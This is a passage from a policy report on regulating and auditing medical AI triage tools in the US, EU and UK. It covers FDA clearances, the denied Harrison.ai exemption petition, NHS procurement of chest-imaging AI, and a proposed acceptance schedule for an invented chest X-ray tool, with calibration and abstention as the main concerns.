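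The regulation's last requirement comes closest to addressing confident errors. A manufacturer could probably meet it by warning about poor image quality, the example in the text, without naming the conditions its software misses with high confidence.

The FDA entry for this product type describes software that gives users no information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". That may discourage manufacturers from displaying a probability next to the flag, in which case an auditor would have to get the scores from the vendor.

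### What Aidoc's clearance summary shows

The FDA's clearance of Aidoc's abdominal CT tool (K252970) shows what evidence the agency accepted in practice. The FDA documents give AUROC, sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals for each of the eleven findings. They contain no calibration results and do not indicate that the tool can abstain.

Based on the published percentages, the software missed about 46 of 1,584 positive cases across the eleven test sets and wrongly flagged about 36 of 1,496 negative ones. The summary does not describe any of the 46 missed cases or give their scores, so a hospital can't tell whether the scores were near the threshold or whether several of the cases looked alike.

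The summary also gives the number of scans by scanner manufacturer, slice thickness and gender, but not the software's accuracy for these groups. For diverticulitis, 47 of the 280 scans came from Siemens machines. If half of those were positive and the software missed none, its true miss rate on Siemens scans could still be as high as 12%. The special controls call for the labelling to include analyses by imaging equipment, so a hospital can ask Aidoc for those analyses.

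In the gender tables for four of the eleven test sets, a few scans had no recorded gender, and all of those scans were positive. An auditor should ask why, because the positive and negative scans may have come partly from different sources. If Aidoc assembled its training data the same way, the model could have learned to recognize the source as well as the disease.

Aidoc tested the default setting and four others that favour either sensitivity or specificity. The summary does not specify which scans Aidoc used to choose these settings. If it used the test scans, the results would somewhat overstate the tool's performance, because settings chosen on a set of scans can do well on those scans partly by luck.

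Aidoc measured the time to notification as evidence of effective triage. It averaged 45 seconds, compared with 10.7 seconds for an earlier Aidoc product, and Aidoc called the two comparable because both save several minutes. Time to notification measures the speed of the software, not how soon a radiologist opened the scan, and the average includes only the emergencies that the software correctly flagged.

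### Which tools count as medical devices

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The exclusion is binding law, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's non-binding interpretation of it. The current version dates from 29 January and replaced one issued on 6 January. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

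1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals, such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to healthcare professionals.
4. It lets them review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

Scan triage software fails the first criterion and remains a device. The same is true of a VLM that analyses photographs for a medical purpose, even if the user took them for another reason. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that he expected the guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI.

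A tool that helps a triage nurse is harder to classify. The FDA does not generally treat single vital-sign readings as a signal pattern, so software that uses only those readings and the patient's complaint could meet the first criterion. But software for time-critical decisions is still a device, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, and emergency triage seems time-critical.

Symptom checkers for patients don't qualify for the exclusion, because it covers only software for professionals. The FDA may still choose not to enforce device rules against some lower-risk products. Whether a general chatbot is legally a device also depends on the use its maker intends, so OpenAI's disclaimer about ChatGPT Health may matter legally.

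This guidance defines which software the FDA oversees without specifying how manufacturers should test it. Older guidance on the clinical evaluation of software covered testing, but the FDA withdrew it on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

The FDA's broadest proposal on evidence is a draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers what manufacturers should submit about their data, testing and monitoring. The FDA did not include a final version in the guidance it issued in early January 2026, and buyers should check whether it has published one since. Even a final version would not be binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means "suggested or recommended, but not required".

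### The petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025, the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software. It asked the agency to exempt four types of software from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions:

- diagnostic software for lesions that may be cancer
- medical image analysers, which detect possible abnormalities
- triage and notification software
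- software that combines detection and diagnosis.

A company would have needed at least one earlier clearance, and for triage software that clearance had to be for triage software. The company would also have had to monitor its products after launch, publish more information and ensure that users were trained. The special controls would have stayed in force, so manufacturers would still have had to test their software, but the FDA would no longer have reviewed the results before the product went on sale. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* notes that companies could still have chosen the ordinary route.

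The petition's deadline favoured the company because, by law, a petition of this kind counts as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days of receiving it, which in this case meant around 20 April 2026. Public comments closed on 27 February.

The American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed the petition nor opposed it outright. Its members worried that an exemption would shift the work of checking software to hospitals without paying them for it. Large institutions might cope, but most radiology practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. If the FDA did grant the petition, the College wanted several changes, including these:

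- An earlier clearance for a narrow tool should not exempt a product built on a general-purpose foundation model, unless the new product does a similar specific task.
- Experience with flat images such as chest X-rays should not count towards an exemption for three-dimensional scans such as CT.
- Manufacturers should publish a summary of each product and its monitoring results, since exempt products would have no public 510(k) summary.
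- Manufacturers should take part in an independent national registry and sell exempt products only to sites that contribute to it.
- The FDA should carry out random and risk-based audits of manufacturers' monitoring.

The College named its own registry, Assess-AI, as an example, so it had an interest in the registry proposal. It also said the FDA's existing database of device problems was not enough, because radiologists who disagree with the software seldom stop work to report it. They simply write the correct finding in the radiology report, so many wrong outputs never reach the database.

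The College also suggested that if only people qualified to read images used an exempt product, the FDA could rely on tests of the software alone instead of studies of how readers perform with it. Harrison.ai later supported a similar idea. The College's suggestion would have weakened the evidence, because qualified readers can still miss a confident error, as the mammography experiment with wrong suggestions showed.

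The FDA denied the petition in a letter dated 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency had received more than 45 comments, and Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that most opposed the proposal. The agency argued that the exemption would not be in the public interest and that the law did not allow it, according to Al-Faruque's *This Week at FDA* (2026).

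One of the FDA's arguments was that a company that has had one product cleared may lack the expertise to choose suitable data, or a suitable standard for correct answers, for a product with another purpose. As evidence, the agency cited all the 510(k) submissions under one detection or diagnosis product code over several years. It had put all of them on hold, in each case partly because of problems with test methods or results. Many of the manufacturers already had a similar product on the market.

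In its response, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure. It argues that if every submission is put on hold, the FDA should re-examine its evidence requirements, because delays keep useful software from patients. The figure alone can't settle this, because a hold means that reviewers wanted more from the manufacturer, not how many of the products would have harmed patients or how many patients the delay could have helped. The figure does show that experienced manufacturers often submit evidence the regulator considers inadequate, which is a reason for hospitals not to treat a company's earlier clearances as proof that its next product works.

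The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe. It replied that nobody may know an output is wrong for an individual patient before it leads to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether the software's flag was right. The FDA was describing the problem of confident errors, and it used that problem to justify reviewing products before sale. However, the special controls still don't tell manufacturers to search for such errors.

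The FDA pointed companies to predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates. Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission. A hospital's software may therefore change while its clearance stays the same, so the hospital should ask whether a product has such a plan and which updates would require a new audit.

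### The European Union's two sets of rules

In the EU, triage software can fall under both the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, and the AI Act. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. From class IIa upwards, an outside organization called a notified body has to assess the manufacturer's compliance before the product can carry a CE mark. The manufacturer has to provide a clinical evaluation, but the regulation sets no minimum accuracy and uses the word "calibration" only for the adjustment of instruments.

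The AI Act imposes further duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which clearly covers software that sorts patients in an emergency department. It is less clear whether the phrase covers software that only reorders scans. Either way, such software is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body.

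Several articles of the Act relate to parts of the audit:

- **Article 9** requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose.
- **Article 13** requires instructions that state the expected accuracy, the metrics used and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect it.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system remain aware of automation bias and override the output.
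- **Article 15** requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life.

A limit on selective risk would be one way to meet Article 9, and a known group of confident errors could count as a circumstance under Article 13, but the Act does not mention either. A manufacturer could declare AUROC, sensitivity and specificity without reporting calibration. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that could be more specific, though following a standard is normally voluntary and only one way to show compliance.

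If a triage tool is a medical device, the notified body includes the AI Act's requirements in its assessment, whereas the provider of an emergency triage system that is not a medical device assesses its own compliance. MDCG 2025-6, guidance that EU authorities issued in 2025, treats the AI Act and EU medical device law as complementary, so compliance with one does not replace compliance with the other.

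The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The maker of an emergency triage tool that falls into both groups should plan for the earlier date. Systems already on sale before the duties begin generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A hospital that buys a tool in 2026 therefore can't count on the AI Act to require this evidence.

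In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change.

### The United Kingdom's older device law

Great Britain regulates triage software with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. The 2002 regulations require manufacturers to show that a device is safe and performs as intended, but contain no specific tests for AI. Some software falls into the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents, but they can report a harmful miss only after someone has recognized it.

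Great Britain also accepts many CE-marked devices, although the Sheffield comparison showed that CE-marked products can differ widely in sensitivity.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the regulator, has been studying what regulation is needed for AI beyond these rules. In 2024 it started the AI Airlock, a programme in which it uses real products to work through regulatory problems with manufacturers and the NHS. One of the pilot products drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report. The pilot examined several questions that auditors also face, such as how to detect fabricated text, explain the model's output to clinicians and spot a decline in performance after launch. The findings inform the MHRA's thinking but don't set a pass mark for calibration or abstention.

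In September 2025, the MHRA set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. These recommendations will create no new legal duties for manufacturers until the government puts them into regulations, so a hospital should check which have become law before relying on them in a purchase.

### The audit's parts in the three jurisdictions

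The US column covers scan triage software under 21 CFR 892.2080. "Later" marks AI Act duties that begin in December 2027 or August 2028.

| Part of the audit | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Binding: stand-alone results with confidence intervals | Binding: clinical evaluation. Later: declared accuracy and metrics | Binding: evidence that the device performs as intended |
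| Calibration of confidence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Abstention and selective risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; later, testing against thresholds of the maker's choice | Not mentioned |
| Changed patients and scanners | Binding: enough cases from important groups | Later: robustness, and circumstances that affect accuracy | No specific test; binding duty to monitor devices in use |
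| Confident errors | Not named; binding: labelling on when the device may fail | Not named; later, known circumstances that affect accuracy | Not named; binding duty to report serious incidents |
| Use by staff | Binding: evidence of effective triage and a description of user training | Later: design that supports oversight and awareness of automation bias | No specific test for AI |
| Outside check | The FDA reviews the manufacturer's results | A notified body for most device software; self-assessment for other triage systems | An outside body for higher classes; self-declaration for the lowest |
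| Guidance | Decision support guidance of January 2026 | MDCG 2025-6 on how the two laws fit together | MHRA guidance on software and AI |
| Proposals | Draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices | Changes to device rules proposed in December 2025 | National commission's advice on a new framework |

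## Making the audit a condition of purchase

Device law sets the conditions for selling a triage tool but doesn't require hospitals to buy one. A hospital can therefore ask for calibration and abstention results that regulators don't require, and buy from another vendor if the first refuses. The NHS in England already has a process for such requests. According to NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, buyers should accept its standard assessment form unchanged and send manufacturers any further requirements as "supplemental requests", as long as these don't duplicate the form.

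How much a hospital can demand from a vendor depends on its bargaining power. CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, lists limited power to negotiate vendor contracts among the centres' difficulties. A large company may refuse a small clinic's request for raw confidence scores, which is one reason for hospitals to buy together.

### Where the demand fits in a purchase

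The following sequence is a proposal, although some hospitals already carry out parts of it:

1. In the tender, the hospital publishes the tests, the limits and the name of the body that will run them. It asks each bidder whether the product returns a confidence score for every case.
2. In a local test, the shortlisted products all analyse the same stored scans from the hospital, which no bidder has seen. This takes far less time than a trial on live cases and rules out the weakest products.
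3. In the contract, the winning vendor agrees to an acceptance schedule, a list of results the tool has to reach before staff use it. Most of the payment depends on it.
4. For acceptance, the tool runs silently on live cases, and the outside auditor compares the results with the schedule.
5. Before renewal, the hospital repeats the main tests on recent cases and looks at what competing products now achieve.

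The limits belong in the tender because a public buyer that adds them after reading the bids gives the losing suppliers grounds for complaint. They also have to be in the contract, since a hospital that has already paid has little left to bargain with.

### What existing standards ask for

The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. NHS England introduced a new form with a quarter fewer questions in February 2026. Manufacturers must keep a completed form for each version of a product, and NHS England's *Conduct a DTAC assessment* also applies the assessment to products on trial. The guidance does not mention calibration or abstention. NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* describes the assessment as essential but not legally required.

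The clinical safety standard DCB0160 applies to the organization that uses the software. A hospital has to assess and manage the clinical risks of a new IT system, and that assessment is a natural place to record any clusters of confident errors that an audit finds. But the current version, 3.2, dates from 2018, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address AI. NHS bodies must "have regard to" the standards, a weaker duty than compliance, though future revisions could become binding.

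A public consultation on the two standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England asked, among other things, whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI. BMJ Group summarizes proposals from researchers who want compliance to count when the NHS judges how well a hospital is run.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its Evidence Standards Framework sets out the evidence buyers should expect for digital health products. In a 2023 early assessment, NICE concluded that AI software for analysing chest X-rays of patients whose family doctors suspected lung cancer needed more research. BS 30440, a British Standard from the same year, is a voluntary framework for validating healthcare AI.

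In the United States, two White House memoranda from April 2025 apply to federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, but not to private hospitals. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use and monitor it afterwards. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI, including contract terms on the use of government data and on dependence on one vendor.

A general duty to test or validate a product does not automatically cover calibration or abstention, so a buyer that relies on the NICE framework, BS 30440 or the memoranda should still name both in the tender.

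The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with CHAI in September 2025. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* advises hospitals to ask vendors three things before buying:

- how they tested and validated the tool for its intended use
- whether they would tune or validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients
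- how they evaluated bias.

Under the guidance, after launch hospitals should assess "confidence in AI tool outputs", among other things. The guidance does not define this phrase, which could mean the tool's confidence or the staff's, and does not mention calibration or abstention.

The Joint Commission has since added a certification, which Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reported in June. The certification is voluntary and covers how a hospital governs, monitors and explains its AI. It does not validate individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, so a certified hospital could still be using a badly calibrated triage tool.

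### Sample contract terms

The most detailed contract language comes from an industry coalition, in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). Its contributors work for hospitals, insurers and device makers such as Philips and Boston Scientific. The guide classes AI-driven triage as high impact, the second-highest of four levels, and tells buyers to ask vendors about confidence thresholds. Its sample clauses cover much of what an audit needs:

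- The vendor gives 30 days' notice of an update, with release notes, and installs it in a test environment first.
- The hospital can delay or reject an update that does not meet its validation criteria, and the vendor helps it return to the previous version if performance falls.
- The hospital can audit the vendor's compliance with the contract at 30 days' notice and bring in outside auditors.
- The vendor revalidates the model at least once a year and reports a drop in performance beyond an agreed size within 48 hours.

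Three of the clauses would need changes for a triage tool. One guarantees "AI model accuracy of no less than [X%]". If the hospital in the running example filled in 95%, software that never flags an X-ray would pass, while the invented tool, with an accuracy of 94.75%, would fail.

Another clause makes "performance benchmarks" confidential for a suggested five years after the contract ends. A hospital that copied this clause could lose the right to publish its own test results. The clause on permitted uses also requires the vendor's written approval before the tool moves from pilot to full use, but in an acceptance test the hospital must approve that move.

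### How NHS hospitals bought chest-imaging AI

*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues in a team led from University College London, examines one of the largest purchases of this kind. NHS England launched the £21 million programme in July 2023. It funded 12 regional imaging networks to introduce AI in 66 NHS Trusts, the organizations that run hospitals.

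Between March and September 2024, the researchers studied ten of the networks. They interviewed 51 people, including radiologists, IT managers and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. Nine networks chose software for chest X-rays and one for CT. In eight networks, the software's functions included putting urgent scans first.

NHS England had expected signed contracts by November 2023 and the first clinical use in December. The three networks that the researchers studied most closely took much longer:

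| Network | Contract signed | In clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| First | March 2024 | September–December 2024 |
| Second | May 2024 | July–December 2024 |
| Third | September 2024 | January 2025 |

By June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start, 43 of the 66 Trusts were using the software.

The delays had several causes:

- The timetable was short and ran through the winter, when hospital staff were busiest.
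- Losing suppliers asked for explanations, alleged bias and in some cases brought legal challenges.
- The networks had no authority to sign for their Trusts. Some had a lead Trust sign a contract that the others had agreed to adopt, while in others every Trust did its own contracting.
- Trusts used different imaging systems, so staff often had to connect the software separately at each one.
- Each Trust had its own safety and data-protection procedures, and many would not accept another Trust's forms.

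Each network received 6.6 bids on average, so the networks had a choice of supplier. But some panel members doubted they could tell good bids from bad ones, and several said the supporting documents were too long or too technical to help them decide. A single report from an outside auditor, with the same tables for every bidder, would help such a panel compare bids. Few bids were tailored to the panels' own hospitals, and Ramsay and colleagues suggest that demonstrations on local imaging systems could help.

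Some sites tested the software on stored scans and ran it in "shadow mode" before using it on patients, so a silent trial is already realistic in ordinary hospitals. In the training sessions Ramsay and colleagues observed, suppliers pointed out a bar showing the AI's confidence in its interpretation. The researchers do not report any check of whether that confidence was accurate.

The programme also shows that a funder can attach conditions to AI purchases. NHS England released the money only after Trusts had supplied baseline data on their services. Seven networks had trouble providing these data quickly, often because staff had to link records from separate systems. An audit needs the same kind of linkage to identify urgent patients, so the hospital should check before the tender that it can link its records.

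The findings may understate the difficulties, because one of the two networks that did not take part was struggling badly with the introduction. The study also ended too early to measure any effect on patients.

### An acceptance schedule for the example hospital

The schedule below is a proposal, and all its limits are invented. It applies to the invented chest X-ray tool in a hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day, 5% of them urgent.

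| Term | Illustrative limit | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | The auditor receives a score for every X-ray, flagged or not; a missing score counts as an abstention | Outside auditor |
| Frozen version | The model, prompt, threshold and image processing stay the same throughout the test | Hospital's IT lead and the vendor |
| Silent sample | 10,000 consecutive X-rays, about 500 of them urgent | Auditor's statistician |
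| Calibration | Confidence within 10 percentage points of the share that is urgent, in every subgroup with at least 100 flagged scans | Radiologists who will act on the flags |
| Selective risk | Fewer than 0.5% of cleared X-rays are urgent, with 95% confidence | Emergency doctors, radiologists and patient representatives |
| Coverage | The tool clears at least 50% of X-rays within that risk | Managers of the radiology department |
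| Confident misses | The 95% upper limit for the share of urgent patients cleared is below 5%; clinicians review each life-threatening condition separately | Clinical safety officer, with the hospital board's approval |
| Publication | The auditor publishes the full results within 60 days, pass or fail | Hospital board, with legal advice |

The selective-risk limit follows from the hospital's judgement that one missed emergency is as bad as 200 extra prompt reads. Doctors can quantify the harm to patients, but how many extra reads are worth doing to avoid it is a question of values, so patients should have a say too.

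A hospital can base the miss ceiling on its current practice. Suppose 5% of urgent chest X-rays already wait more than six hours for a reader. A tool that sent more than 5% of urgent X-rays to the back of the queue would probably leave more of them waiting that long than now. If the hospital considers its current figure unacceptable, it should choose a lower ceiling.

The sample size depends on that ceiling. With 500 urgent patients, the 95% upper limit stays below 5% if the tool clears no more than 16 of them. A tool that truly clears 2.4% of urgent patients would fail this test by chance about one time in ten. With 6,000 X-rays and 300 urgent patients, a tool could clear no more than eight and still pass, and the same 2.4% tool would fail about three times in ten. The larger sample also benefits the vendor, because such a tool is less likely to fail by chance, but it takes 100 days to collect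 instead of 60.

The managers can work out the coverage at which the tool pays for itself. If a quick look at an X-ray takes three minutes, sorting 36,500 X-rays a year takes 1,825 hours. Suppose the licence, maintenance and monitoring cost as much as 900 hours of staff time. The tool then has to clear about 49% of X-rays to break even, rounded up to 50% in the schedule. The department could accept lower coverage if it also values getting to flagged emergencies sooner.

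The calibration limit depends on how staff use the confidence score they see. If radiologists interrupt other work for any flag scored above 90%, they expect at most one false alarm in ten and might accept two. That allows a gap of ten points. With 100 flagged scans, the margin of error on a share of 90% is about six points, so the audit can detect a large gap but not a small one. If a subgroup has fewer flagged scans, the auditor reports its calibration as unknown, and staff see the flag without a score.

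A ten-point gap would be far too large for cleared scans, where the tolerated risk is only half a point, so the auditor repeats the selective-risk test on them in each subgroup. For example, the tool cleared one urgent X-ray from the hospital's portable machine, so it would need at least about 950 cleared X-rays from that machine to pass. Until then, a person would sort that machine's X-rays.

### How the invented tool would do

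At its 99.5% threshold, the tool meets the limits on coverage (60%), selective risk (0.2%) and confident misses (2.4% of urgent patients, with an upper limit of 3.9%).

The tool fails on calibration, because only 65% of the scans it flagged at 95% confidence were urgent. It would also fail the clinical review, because its 12 misses included 4 of the 10 patients with free air under the diaphragm.

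The vendor can fix one problem by recalibrating the scores, and the hospital can fix the other by forbidding the tool to clear X-rays ordered for abdominal pain. That rule lowers coverage to 55.5%, which is still above the minimum. Coverage would have fallen below a minimum of 60%, so the hospital should not set the minimum at the highest coverage the vendor promises.

### After a failed test

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample contract gives a vendor 30 days to correct problems that an audit finds. That is too short for a triage tool if the retest needs another 100 days of X-rays, so the hospital should write a separate period into the schedule. What happens next could depend on which limit the tool missed:

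- If it fails on calibration, the vendor refits the scores on separate labelled cases. Until the new scores pass, staff see flags without confidence figures.
- If it fails on coverage, it may be safe but not worth its price. The hospital can negotiate a lower one or withdraw.
- If it fails on selective risk or confident misses, it may not clear scans. The hospital can still use it to flag them, provided the flags passed their own tests.

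The vendor should get one retest, on new cases. A tool exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing a single test, and nearly 10% if it can try twice. The hospital can keep the overall chance within 5% by allowing 2.5% in each test, which lowers the permitted misses among 500 urgent patients from 16 to 15.

The buyer would pay the vendor a fixed fee for its work on the trial, whatever the result, and the rest of the price on acceptance. If the tool fails the retest, either side can withdraw, and the results are still published.

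### After a model update

Under the sample clauses, a hospital may reject an update, but it needs evidence, which the labelled X-rays from the silent trial can provide. The auditor runs the new version on them and reviews the cases where it disagrees with the old one. If the new version clears 20 urgent X-rays instead of 12, it exceeds the ceiling, and the hospital keeps the old version. This check needs no new patients or labels, but a change that requires a fuller audit, such as a new scanner, still needs recent local cases.

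The stored X-rays stay useful for testing only if the vendor never trains on them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests a clause that forbids vendors from using a hospital's data to train or improve models without written consent. If the vendor complies, the clause also keeps the test cases out of the next version's training data. The auditor should give the vendor totals instead of results for each X-ray, and replace part of the set every year.

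Security patches can't always wait for a full comparison. The guide suggests 72 hours' notice for them, compared with 30 days for other updates. A patch that doesn't change the model should produce exactly the same scores on the stored X-rays. The hospital's own staff can check whether the scores match, and if any score differs, they should treat the patch as a model update.

A hospital's right to reject an update is of little use if the vendor runs the software on its own servers and switches off the old version. The contract should require the vendor to keep the previous version available until the new one has passed the audit, or let the hospital suspend the service and stop paying. These terms would apply even if the vendor's regulator had approved the update in advance.

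### One audit for several small hospitals

For a single hospital, the test could outweigh the tool's savings. Two clinicians who each label 10,000 X-rays, at three minutes per X-ray, need 1,000 hours in total. At 60% coverage, the hypothetical tool saves 1,095 hours a year and costs the equivalent of 900 hours, a net saving of 195. The labelling alone would therefore use up about five years of net savings. This calculation leaves out the benefit to patients whose emergencies staff find sooner, but few managers would approve the purchase with so long a wait for net savings.

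If 20 small hospitals shared the test, each would take 25 days to collect its share of chest X-rays, at 20 a day, and spend about 50 hours on labelling. Each contract would then need only one more condition, that the vendor may install only a version that has passed the shared audit.

NHS England already has rules for organizations that buy a product together. A lead organization assesses the product, but each of the others remains responsible for making sure it meets the requirements, and can either take part in the lead's assessment or review its documents. It is not yet settled how this should work for AI. The 2026 consultation included questions about how the safety standards could better support small organizations and apply to similar technology in several places.

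The English chest-imaging programme suggests that, before the tender, the hospitals should agree on who signs the contract, a single set of safety forms, and a project manager with time for the work. One network had already standardized its IT systems and could set up the software's priority codes for all its Trusts at once. Another used the programme to move to a common imaging system, which delayed the AI but may make later purchases easier.

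Each hospital would still need its own short silent trial, but that trial would include too few urgent patients to certify a different threshold. A hospital that wants to clear more scans than the others would have to collect enough cases to justify doing so.
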